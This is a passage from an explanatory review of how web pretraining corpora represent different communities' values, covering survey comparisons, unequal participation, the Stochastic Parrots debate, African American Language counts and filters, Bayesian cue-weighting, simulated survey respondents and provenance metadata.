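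*Measuring political culture in multiethnic societies* (2000) compared answers about ten democratic values in 16 countries and found that ethnic groups within a country often differed far more than countries did. This does not necessarily contradict the previous paragraph, because the study compared group averages with country averages. Two ethnic groups' averages can be further apart than two countries' even when both gaps are small compared with the differences among individuals.

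The same index can compare countries. For the question about caring for parents, in a pool of equal numbers of Chinese and Dutch respondents, $H_{total}$ is about 0.49 and $H_{within}$ about 0.15, so differences between the two countries account for 69% of the variation. Few questions divide countries so sharply. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of students on an American MBA course, used an adapted version that covers many questions at once. On that version, the distance between the United States and the foreign students' home countries ranged from 0.025 to 0.192.

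Even so, a person's full set of answers usually reveals their country. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on survey answers from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and it identified the right country 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In *Machine Learning Culture*, classifiers that distinguished Americans from people of one other country were 95.5% accurate on average.

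These results are compatible with large variation inside each country because small differences between countries add up across questions. Suppose 60% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% in another do. The index for that statement is only 0.04, and guessing a person's country from their answer is right 60% of the time. With 41 independent statements like this, guessing from the majority of the person's answers is right about 90% of the time. Likewise, a country's text might be distinctive as a whole even though a writer's country is a poor guide to their view on most questions.

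### Forums that share a language

Communities differ in their values even when they write in the same language on the same site. Weld and colleagues surveyed 2,769 people from 2,151 subreddits and asked them to rank nine values. These values came from an earlier study, *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, in which Reddit users described what they valued in their own words. Quality of content most often came first, while size and democracy generally came last. Subreddits differed most over safety, meaning the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour. It ranked first in 171 of them and last in 176.

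Those two counts are probably less reliable than they look. Only 404 subreddits had three or more responses, so many of the 347 extreme rankings must reflect the view of one or two members. Comparisons between types of forum are more reliable because they pool more responses. Members of news forums rated trustworthiness 2.62 points higher than members of meme forums did, on an eight-point scale, and members of forums for groups such as teenagers or Indians rated inclusion 1.21 points higher than members of forums for sharing pictures and videos.

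Members of the same forum also disagreed 47% more about how safe it was than about the current state of the other values. This is partly a factual dispute, and Weld and colleagues think members who have been harassed probably see a danger that others miss. An average over the whole forum would largely hide the harassed members' view. The survey is about how a forum should run, so it can't show whether news readers and meme fans differ on matters such as caring for parents.

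### Comparing text with survey answers

In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) tested whether a community's posts reveal the values its members report in surveys. They trained one classifier to detect which of ten basic values (such as tradition, security or benevolence) a post concerns, and another to judge whether the post supports or opposes that value. They then ran both on posts from 11,616 subreddits.

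For forums about US states, the results matched surveys fairly well. States whose forums discussed tradition more tended to have more conservative (correlation 0.55) and more religious (0.63) populations. But the measure counts all discussion of tradition, including attacks on it. The forums for religion and for atheism both discussed tradition a lot, and both were negative about it on balance.

The match did not hold across 32 countries, where the correlation between values in a country's Reddit posts and values in questionnaires averaged −0.03 across the ten values. Reddit's users may be less typical of some countries than of others, and people may react to events online in ways they wouldn't in a questionnaire. The team also translated the posts into English before classifying them, which may have obscured some of the values they expressed. The result is a good reason not to infer a country's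 values from its forum posts, but it doesn't show which of these problems caused the mismatch.

### Unequal participation

In most communities, a few members write most of the text. Joseph and colleagues collected 15,160 Twitter accounts from people who had answered surveys in 2020 and early 2021. Only 52.4% of the accounts had ever tweeted, and 22% had tweeted about Donald Trump. Those 3,323 accounts produced 485,906 tweets about him, an average of 146 each.

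The people who write most tend to hold different views from everyone else, because people tend to write about what they feel strongly about. Suppose 20% of a community firmly believe that children must nurse their parents and write ten posts each on the subject, while the other 80% think it depends and write one each. The firm view then appears in about 71% of the posts.

Unequal participation therefore leaves strong opinions overrepresented relative to undecided ones. Joseph and colleagues read 1,372 tweets by people whose survey answers they had, and judged each person's position from the tweet. In the surveys, 44% of people were neutral on Covid vaccines and 37% on lockdowns, but the researchers almost never found a clearly neutral tweet. The surveys' neutral category was broad, including people "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated, and many people tweeted months after the survey, when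 they had made up their minds. The delay doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because a person's tweet matched their survey answer less often than two of their survey answers given a similar time apart matched each other.

### Silence and censorship

People also keep quiet about views that are unpopular where they write. Leaving neutral answers aside, about 30% of the people whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer in the survey, and about 25% of those who seemed to oppose Trump had backed him. These rates don't apply to Twitter users in general, because Joseph and colleagues sampled similar numbers from each side. Some people had also changed their minds, such as vaccine sceptics who later got vaccinated. But the tweets consistently seemed more liberal than the survey answers, and Twitter leaned left at the time. Self-censorship makes a platform's dominant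 opinion look more common than it is, so text from a conservative forum would overstate support for conservative views.

Censorship shifts a community's text towards the views of whoever can delete it. Moderators can remove posts on Reddit, so a forum's surviving posts may reflect their priorities more than its members'. Governments can censor a whole country's web, and state-coordinated media in China also add text of their own.

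### Writing for an audience

Much online writing is a performance, which skews the record towards what readers reward. A son who resents nursing his father may still post a loving message on his father's birthday. Reddit votes reward much, but not all, of what people say they value. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) compared the values found in highly upvoted Reddit comments with lists of what users and moderators say they want. The comments showed 11 of the 18 kinds of value on the users' list that a comment's text could reveal, and 14 of the 21 qualities on the moderators' list.

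Forums also differ in what they reward. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that what predicts approval in one type of forum often counts against a comment in another, and that language models without special training miss most of what forums value, including in-jokes and casual humour. A joke that wins votes on a meme forum may be weak evidence of what its author thinks is right.

Survey respondents also adjust what they say to their audience. Most people would be uncomfortable telling an interviewer in their home that they owe their parents nothing, so the 98% agreement in China may be somewhat inflated. A mismatch between posts and survey answers therefore doesn't show that the posts are wrong. Joseph and colleagues conclude that neither source is the better measure of opinion, because people answer a researcher's question in a survey but choose what to say in a post.

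### Text by outsiders

Outsiders write much of the text about some communities, which skews the record towards what outsiders notice. Journalists are more likely to write about the Jehovah's Witnesses when a patient refuses blood than when a congregation holds an ordinary meeting, so a corpus may associate the faith with transfusions far more than its members do. At least one experiment has found that models misportray some groups in this way when imitating them.

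Researchers have measured this problem less than the others. When Borenstein and colleagues chose forums to represent each country, they checked them by hand and left out those used mainly by tourists or other non-residents. A developer with billions of pages can't check each one by hand, and a page about a community often doesn't reveal whether its author belongs to it.

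## The view that web corpora speak mainly for dominant groups

If outsiders write most of the text about a community, its members have little influence on how a model learns to describe it. Many researchers think this is normal for groups with little power. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the best-known statement of this view, argues that large web corpora encode a "hegemonic" outlook, that of the most powerful groups, and that collecting more text doesn't correct this. The paper draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements.

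### Why more text need not mean more voices

People in rich countries and younger people are more likely to be online, so they write more of the web. Harassment then drives away some people from other groups. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that had sent them. Each departure makes a site less welcoming to similar people, so more of them leave. Some set up their own forums, but crawlers tend to miss sites that few others link to, such as blogs where older people discuss age discrimination. Filters then remove some of the pages that crawlers do find. A blocklist that includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, deletes pages from sites that LGBTQ people built for one another.

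According to this argument, each step in building a corpus reduces the same groups' share of the text. A corpus ten times as large, collected in the same way, would then contain ten times as much text from every group, so their shares would not change.

Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) repeat the point about access in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*. They say 37% of the world’s people have little or no internet, although the share now offline is closer to 27%. They add that much cultural knowledge isn’t in digital form, so a better crawler wouldn’t find it.

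The evidence supports most of these steps, but the losses don't all fall on less dominant groups. Nearly every filter that Lucy and colleagues tested, for instance, kept individuals' pages more often than organisations'.

Bender and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the population. They cite no count that would establish this. They cite a finding that GPT-2's training data included 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums, but this shows only that such text was present. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 20% of Common Crawl sentences describing white people do so negatively, a higher share than for any other racial group, often with words like "supremacist" and "racists".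 Writers seldom mention that someone is white unless race is the subject, so this doesn't measure how people writing online regard white people in general. But it suggests that much of the text about white supremacy condemns it.

A corpus can also be useful without mirroring the population. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, argues that a model may rightly reflect language as people use it, including slurs. A model trained on text without slurs couldn't detect them, and a historian may want a model that reflects a past society's prejudices. Goldberg agrees that size doesn't guarantee diversity but denies that this makes size harmful.

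In *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, Rogers (2021) accepts Goldberg's point where the corpus is a fair sample of what someone wants to study. GPT-2's corpus, for instance, is a fair sample of what Reddit users link to. The problem arises when a developer offers a model trained on that corpus as general-purpose. Goldberg's reply therefore holds for research tools but does little to defend a chatbot meant for everyone.

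### Old text and new norms

Bender and colleagues also worry about "value-lock", in which a model trained on a fixed corpus keeps repeating older norms after society has changed. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they revised articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before these changes would have learned from the older, less complete coverage.

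In 2021, they doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. Companies now release models much more often, though not every release involves new pretraining. Even a new corpus still contains the old pages, which can outnumber the new ones for years.

This lag affects any new view, including one that a powerful group has just adopted, so it is mainly a bias towards the past. Press coverage adds the bias towards dominant groups. Bender and colleagues cite research showing that news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests and report violent ones, so some movements enter the corpus only through hostile coverage and others never enter it.

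### Counting African American Language

The fullest recent test of the view concerns a dialect. African American Language has its own grammatical rules, and many African Americans speak it, though not all. "He be driving", for instance, means that he drives regularly. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran a classifier over 12 open corpora and counted the documents for which this dialect was the likeliest label. They added the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu as a baseline. These are some of the results:

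| Corpus | Documents | Share in African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |

FineWeb is about 6,000 times the size of OpenWebText and has the same share, which is good evidence that size doesn't increase diversity. Filtering seems to matter more. The lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has the highest share, although that estimate comes from a sample and could be off by half.

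Deas and colleagues call the dialect underrepresented compared with US demographics. Its share of the text is far below the Black share of the US population, about one in seven, but population is a poor benchmark because the corpora include writers from every English-speaking country, and people who speak the dialect at home often write in mainstream English. Even in conversation, speakers use its distinctive grammar only intermittently. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, took 100 turns from interviews in which African Americans talked with someone they knew well, and a classifier found at least one of five features of the dialect in only 14 of them. The shares in the table therefore measure text in the dialect, and the share written by African Americans must be higher.

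### Lyrics, adverts and imitation

The classifier also makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of the dialect judge 1,054 of the texts it had picked from C4. The judges found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts where the classifier was least confident (a probability of 0.5 to 0.6), but in only 23% of those where it was most confident (above 0.9). Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Weighting each confidence band by its size gives about 42% overall, so the true share in C4 may be less than half of what the table gives, unless the classifier also missed a lot of text in the dialect.

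The judges thought native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts that did contain features of African American Language. Most of these texts seemed to be machine-generated, and the rest included forum posts and company accounts borrowing the style to sell things, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". Combined, the two estimates suggest that only about a fifth of the documents the classifier picked were written in African American Language by someone who speaks it.

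Song lyrics are another source of distortion. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled as African American Language share a run of eight tokens with a hip hop song. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate because their lyrics collection is incomplete. But eight tokens can be as few as six words, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Hip hop is part of Black culture, but someone who learned the dialect mostly from lyrics would have a distorted idea of how people speak in everyday conversation.

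These findings support the view better than the raw shares do. When machines, marketers and imitators probably wrote half of the text in a community's dialect, a model trained on that text has plenty of material that could lead it to misportray the community and little that could correct the mistake.

### Disagreement about stereotypes

The judges also rated 28.9% of the dialect texts in C4 as inappropriate for a language model to write and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. These figures are much less reliable than the others. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It was 0.62 for whether a native speaker had written a text, 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes.

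The agreement scores are imprecise. The three judges had only 50 texts in common, and the scores for appropriateness and stereotypes rest on about 14 texts. The researchers deliberately left both terms undefined to capture the judges' own views. Still, three different speakers might easily have produced very different percentages, so the finding that "over a quarter" of C4's dialect text is unsuitable reflects three people's opinions, not a property of the corpus.

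The disagreement also makes it harder to fix the corpus by asking the community. All three judges were native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics, yet they couldn't agree on which texts demeaned them. A developer who deleted whatever one speaker found offensive could delete text that another speaker would want to keep.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still associate African Americans with stereotypes about their upbringing, though they express these in a very positive tone. The paper names training data as the likely cause. That is plausible, but a model's output alone can't show where a stereotype came from.

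### How sixteen filters treat the dialect

Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) likewise found that automated systems disproportionately flag mentions of transgender people and women. Two annotators read sentences that filters had flagged and would have kept 88.5% of them.

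The result for the dialect is less damning than it sounds. The test used texts that the classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being in the dialect, but the judges had found the dialect in under a third of such texts in C4. If the same is true of RedPajama-v2, the filters were mostly rejecting lists of keywords, as developers intend.

A further test avoided this problem by using transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics known to be in the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. The filters therefore seem to favour the most natural examples, but the web has very few such transcripts. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. This fits the earlier finding that C4's blocklist wasn't the main reason the dialect was scarce.

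### Whether a dialect stands for a set of values

None of these counts measures values. Speakers of African American Language disagree about religion, politics and what they owe their parents. A Black church that publishes its sermons in mainstream English adds its values to the corpus without adding to the dialect's share. Deas and colleagues reply that language and culture are closely linked. They are, but a company can use the dialect in an advert without belonging to the culture.

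This objection is largely right. *Data Caricatures* shows that a way of speaking is scarce and often faked, which matters in itself, but not that its speakers' outlook is equally scarce. To show that, researchers would have to know who wrote each page and what the writer believed, and web pages seldom reveal either.

### A small share of a very large corpus

A tiny share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text. FineWeb's 0.03% comes to roughly 14 million documents. Even if speakers of the dialect wrote only a fifth of these, a model could train on almost three million of their documents, far more than any person could read.

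De Timmerman and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is enough for a model to recognise the dialect but perhaps not to use it as people do. The researchers asked small commercial models from 2025 to find five grammatical features in the interviews. The best, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before it answers, scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. When asked to write the next turn of each conversation, the models used at least one of the features in 5% to 7.5% of turns, compared with 14% for the people. The model that was best at finding the features used them least often.

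The human figure rests on only 100 turns, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 22%. Post-training may also explain the gap, since these were finished chatbots. It also isn't clear that the gap harms anyone, since De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated chatbots lower when the chatbots used more of its features. The reply about quantity is therefore right about what models can recognise, but a model that can recognise a dialect won't necessarily use it unprompted.

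### Curation and its critics

Bender and colleagues want developers to choose what goes into a corpus instead of collecting everything and then removing the worst. Developers would seek out communities that write little online, perhaps by borrowing from oral history. They would also budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they could document. Mihalcea and colleagues similarly want communities to help gather the data.

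The argument for choosing sources is stronger than the one for keeping corpora small. OpenWebText is small and has only 2,684 documents in African American Language, a count not corrected for the classifier's errors. Choosing sources doesn't guarantee inclusion either, because the result depends on what curators select for. FineWeb-Edu is highly selective and has the lowest share of these documents of all the corpora compared.

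Quality filters now mostly select text that improves models' test scores. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that quality filtering has long dominated because it produces models that do better on tests of common sense. Deas and colleagues note that such tests draw on sources like exams and video captions, where the dialect is unlikely to appear. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification* calls for more diversity, with computer code as its main example.

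Goldberg's sharpest objection is about who has the power to decide which words and attitudes a model shouldn't learn. Goldberg regards the beliefs behind *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as North American and left-leaning. A proposal by Udagawa and colleagues shows how much such decisions can matter. To make a corpus fairer, they would cut negative sentences about each group to at most 1% of the sentences that mention it. Their method could remove a sentence reporting that three white men made racist comments while assaulting someone, so a rule meant to protect one group from stereotypes would also leave fewer reports of attacks on another.

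Rogers grants that no single set of choices is correct, and gives the example of skin tone, which stands for race in the United States but for ethnicity, caste and class in India. But taking whatever text is easiest to get is also a choice, so Rogers concludes that developers should document their choices and let users see whom a model represents.

Rogers is right that curation is unavoidable, since developers already filter their corpora. Goldberg's objection therefore can't justify leaving corpora as they are, although it does count against letting a few developers curate for everyone. Documenting the curation only partly addresses this objection, because users who dislike a developer's choices need another model to switch to.

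Careful collection is also slow. The 48 interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues used contain about 354,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels, while web corpora contain billions of documents.

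## The view that one model can hold many communities' outlooks

Some researchers think one model can hold many communities' outlooks at once, including those of small communities. They accept that a few groups write most of the web, but they think the cue in a prompt determines which outlook the model expresses. Their argument starts from the training loss.

### The best fit to a mixed corpus

Suppose that each document in a corpus comes from a single community. The probability that a randomly chosen document reads $x$ is then

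$$P(x) = \sum_g w_g\, p_g(x)$$

Here $w_g$ is community $g$'s text share and $p_g(x)$ is the probability that a document by its members reads $x$. (The earlier formula for text share used these letters for other quantities.) A model that gives each document the probability $Q(x)$ has an average loss of

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The term $H(P)$ is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$, so the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the whole mixture of communities.

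When a prompt contains a cue $c$, Bayes' rule gives each community a new weight, and the model's answer $y$ follows the new weights:

$$w_g(c) = \frac{w_g\, p_g(c)}{\sum_h w_h\, p_h(c)}, \qquad P(y \mid c) = \sum_g w_g(c)\, p_g(y \mid c)$$

Suppose community A writes 90% of a corpus and community B writes 10%. On whether children must nurse their ailing parents, 80% of the answers in A's texts are yes, compared with 10% in B's. Without a cue, the model answers yes at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. That is close to A's rate, so the critics of web corpora are right about the default. If a developer makes the model always give its likeliest answer, it answers yes every time, and B's usual answer never appears.

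Now suppose the prompt includes a phrase that is 20 times more likely to appear in B's text than in A's. The weights become 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for B, so B's share of the total weight is 2.0 / 2.9, or about 69%. The model then outputs yes about 32% of the time, and its most likely answer is no, even though it hasn't been retrained and B's share of the training text hasn't changed.

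### Small communities need stronger cues

The table uses the same arithmetic to show how much a small text share matters. It gives B's weight after one or more cues that are each 20 times more likely in B's text, assuming the cues are independent.

| B's text share | No cue | One cue | Two cues | Three cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 44% |

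Because the effects of cues multiply, a community whose share of the text is cut to a hundredth needs only about one and a half more cues. A fourth cue would bring even the smallest community in the table to 94%. This is the best reason to think a tiny share of a huge corpus can be enough.

Real cues are weaker than this because they overlap. Someone who mentions an ancestral shrine is also more likely to mention tomb-sweeping, so the second detail adds little to the first. A cue also raises the weight of everyone who uses it, including outsiders. If journalists write about the shrine as often as members do, the model may continue with a journalist's account of the community, which is one way it can misportray them.

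The derivation assumes a perfect fit to the corpus, which no real model achieves. A model with too few parameters has to represent some outlooks less accurately, and critics think these are the outlooks of minorities. Post-training also moves a model away from the best fit to the corpus, so the argument applies most directly to base models.

### Do trained networks behave like the formula?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The paper assumes that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the pattern of a short biography, and that the model must infer the concept to predict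 the text. Its formula is the mixture formula with concepts in place of communities.

They proved that as the number of examples in the prompt grows, the model's top answer becomes the best one possible, provided the right concept differs enough from the others. This happens because each example, through the multiplication in the table above, makes the wrong concepts less probable relative to the right one, so their weights shrink exponentially.

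The proof assumes that the model fits its training data exactly. It assumes too that the concept behind the prompt was among those behind the training data, so a cue can't select a community whose writing isn't in the corpus. The proof also requires concepts to differ, so a cue can't separate two communities whose texts look alike.

Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on artificial text. The networks learned from examples as predicted, but only when the training text had hidden concepts. Some results fit the theory less well. The order of the examples affected accuracy, although in the simple mixture the order of independent cues makes no difference. In some settings, the networks also did better with no examples than with a few.

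Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran a more exact test in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on artificial sequences and compared their predictions with those of an ideal Bayesian predictor. In one experiment, each sequence came from one of three families of sources, and neither the transformer nor the ideal predictor was told which. After seeing four tokens, the better transformers' loss exceeded the ideal by only 0.003 to 0.005 bits per token. (Guessing a fair coin toss gives a loss of 1 bit.) The network behaves as the mixture formula describes, weighting the three possible origins and updating those weights as it reads.

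Some structure was much harder for the networks to learn. When the pattern linking the tokens was hidden and changed from sequence to sequence, two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the pattern. Eight-layer transformers with more training came close to ideal performance. By analogy, a model might quickly learn to use an obvious cue, such as a country's name, but need far more capacity and text to use a subtle one.

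Feder and Urbanke also scrambled the tokens so that the sequences no longer belonged to any family in the training data. Even after 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was still about 2.3 bits per token, almost exactly the same as the ideal predictor's. A longer prompt didn't make up for the missing training data. But a real community missing from the corpus still shares most of its language with others, so a detailed prompt might help more in that case.

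Another experiment, in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), found that a transformer trained on two kinds of regression problem combined them much as Bayes' rule requires. All these tests use artificial data because, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) explains, nobody knows the correct weights for natural language, so researchers can't tell whether a model has calculated them or learned a shortcut that gives similar answers. The experiments show that networks can learn to weigh possible sources correctly, but they don't measure how accurately a large model weighs a Dutch nurse against a Confucian scholar as the possible source of a text.

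### Models of authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) states the view most clearly for beliefs. It describes a hypothetical encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but each article by a type A or type B author is consistent.

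Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network on them without labeling the authors. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an O author, close to the equal split in the training data. A simple classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A's articles, it produced A's statements 89% of the time.

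According to Andreas, it makes little sense to ask what this network believes, because only the authors it imitates have beliefs. The same would apply to a base model's view on the ailing father. The model has no commitment at the start, and the words it happens to produce act as further cues. In the example of A and B, if the uncued model says no, B's weight rises from 10% to 33%, and the rest of the text will lean more towards B.

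The encyclopedia is far simpler than the web, since its authors list statements at random and their beliefs fall into exactly three types. But Andreas also describes an experiment on GPT-3 with questions that most web pages answer wrongly. GPT-3 answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories, and still only 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the differences must have come from the kind of author each prompt implied.

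Andreas warns that current models only approximate this picture and probably infer much less about authors who write in languages with little text online. Those are often the communities that a model would most need a cue to represent.

### Communities with overlapping views

No community has written about everything, which raises the question of whether a model can work out what the rural religious community would say about egg freezing if its members have never discussed it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied a similar question about truth in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They proposed that models learn to group similar authors, with the BBC and the New York Times in one cluster and conspiracy sites in another, and then extend each cluster's habits to new topics.

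Joshi and colleagues' evidence comes partly from Alpaca, a small chatbot that they trained further on true answers to common misconceptions. After this training, Alpaca answered 74% of unrelated questions truthfully, up from 39%. Training it on false answers instead lowered the rate to 10%. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model about the climate, so they conclude that the training made Alpaca imitate truthful authors in general.

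The model may also have learned the quirks of the test, since Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the rate of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, a drop too large to be chance.

An experiment with arithmetic shows when this kind of extension works. Joshi and colleagues invented authors who interpreted symbols correctly or incorrectly, and trained a small network on their equations. In one version, some authors were right about nearly every symbol and others were wrong about nearly all of them. The network then correctly predicted how a reliable author would use a symbol that author had never used. In the other version, each author was right about some symbols and wrong about others, with little overlap. The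 network predicted that a reliable author would get a new symbol wrong, because the most similar author in the training data had done so.

This suggests that a model will fill gaps in a small community's text with the views of the larger community it most resembles. That works when the small community holds views that usually go together. It would fail for a church that opposes both abortion and all war, if most churches that write like it support the army. The model's answer would sound plausible, and a user outside the church probably wouldn't notice the mistake. The analogy is loose, because the experiment labeled each author and its symbols had right answers.

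Joshi and colleagues also found that their network computed both the right and the wrong answer to an equation before giving one of them. Nobody has shown that large models do the same with values, but if they do, they have conflicting outlooks available at the same time, which would fit this view.

### Simulated survey respondents

The best-known early test on real people's opinions comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued that GPT-3 contained "not just one bias" but many, each belonging to a different part of the population. They wrote a short first-person description of each participant in the American National Election Studies, including details such as race, age, party and church attendance. They then had the model complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", and did the same for 2012 and 2020.

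The model's choices matched the participants' reported votes closely, with correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for the three elections. For the 2020 election, its choices matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53% of people who leaned to neither party, which is barely better than chance.

That contrast suggests that GPT-3's predictions relied heavily on party. A description that includes "I am a strong Republican" is a very strong cue to how that person voted, so the high correlations don't show that GPT-3 captured the outlooks of people whose views are harder to guess. A vote is also a choice between two candidates, and people with quite different values may choose the same one for different reasons.

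In a second experiment, which left more room for error, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 write four words describing each party's supporters, as real respondents had done. The 2,873 people who judged the lists thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by humans. They could also guess the writer's politics from both, though somewhat less often from GPT-3's lists (53%) than from the human ones (60%). The model had apparently reproduced how partisans insult each other, which is part of a community's text.

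The study's lasting contribution is a method of weighting the model's answers by each community's share of the population instead of its share of the text. A researcher gives the model descriptions of people in the same proportions as the real population and combines the answers. If A and B each make up half of a country and perfect cues exist for both, the combined yes rate is 45%, compared with 73% without cues. But the method can't correct an inaccurate portrayal of a community.

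Later work has been less encouraging. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated part of the study and found that results depend on how researchers set up the simulation, and that the most successful set-ups often used little or no demographic information. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed findings. However, it also cites an analysis of European survey data in which adding a country's name raised the typical correlation with real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

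### Keeping a record of where text came from

In most pretraining, developers remove a page's address, so the model has to infer the page's origin from the text. They could instead keep provenance metadata, a record of the source that the model reads along with the document. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), the idea goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 model trained on documents with labels such as their source.

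Gao and colleagues put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and omitted it for the rest. The resulting model, with 1.6 billion parameters, matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more data. Users could also steer the model by putting a web address before a prompt. It scored 60.9% on common-sense questions with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

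When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, the average score was just as good. The main benefit therefore came from marking which documents came from the same site, not from the address's meaning. This is promising for representing communities, because a parish's website can identify a much narrower group than a country or language does. But the tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show that the grouping preserves a community's values.

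Labels can also make a model worse at using weak cues. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars, labelling half of the sentences with their grammar. Given the first five tokens of an unlabelled sentence, a model trained without labels completed it correctly 81% of the time, while the one trained with full labels never did. With 25 tokens, the two did equally well. Training with labels might therefore help a user who states where they live but harm one who gives only a faint hint.

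### A controlled test with news from four continents

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether provenance metadata helps a model give different answers in different places. They trained pairs of models on the same English-language news from 18 countries. One model in each pair was trained with every article's web address, country and continent, and the other with the article alone.

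The test had 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which office publishes the census. Researchers asked each question twice, each time labelled for a different country. A model passed only if it favoured the locally correct answer both times.

| Model size | Labels only in the prompt | Labels in training and in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
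| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Training with metadata raised the switching rate by 1.7 points in the smaller model and 2.8 in the larger one. Most of the switching came from the cue in the prompt, since models trained without labels still switched 78% and 89% as often as those trained with them. The prompts also named the country in plain words, which any model trained on news could use. Without a cue, the two prompts were identical, so no model could switch.

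The gains from metadata are small, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The larger models did far better than the smaller ones, but their prompts were worded slightly differently, so size may not fully explain the difference. Even the best model failed on three-quarters of the pairs.

This was a test of facts, and values are harder because people in the same country disagree about them. Sri Lanka has one census office, so a model that picks it is fully correct. But a model that always answered no for the Netherlands on caring for parents would leave out the 16% who say yes. In side tests on opinions and values, the larger model with labels in both training and prompts did 8.4 points better than a model with neither on a set of international opinion questions, but no better on a test built from the World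 Values Survey. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

The web address alone improved text prediction nearly as much as the full metadata did. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code, and an address also identifies the newspaper. Models trained without metadata still learned something about where articles came from. A classifier applied to one such model's internal state could identify an article's country from its headline 52% of the time.

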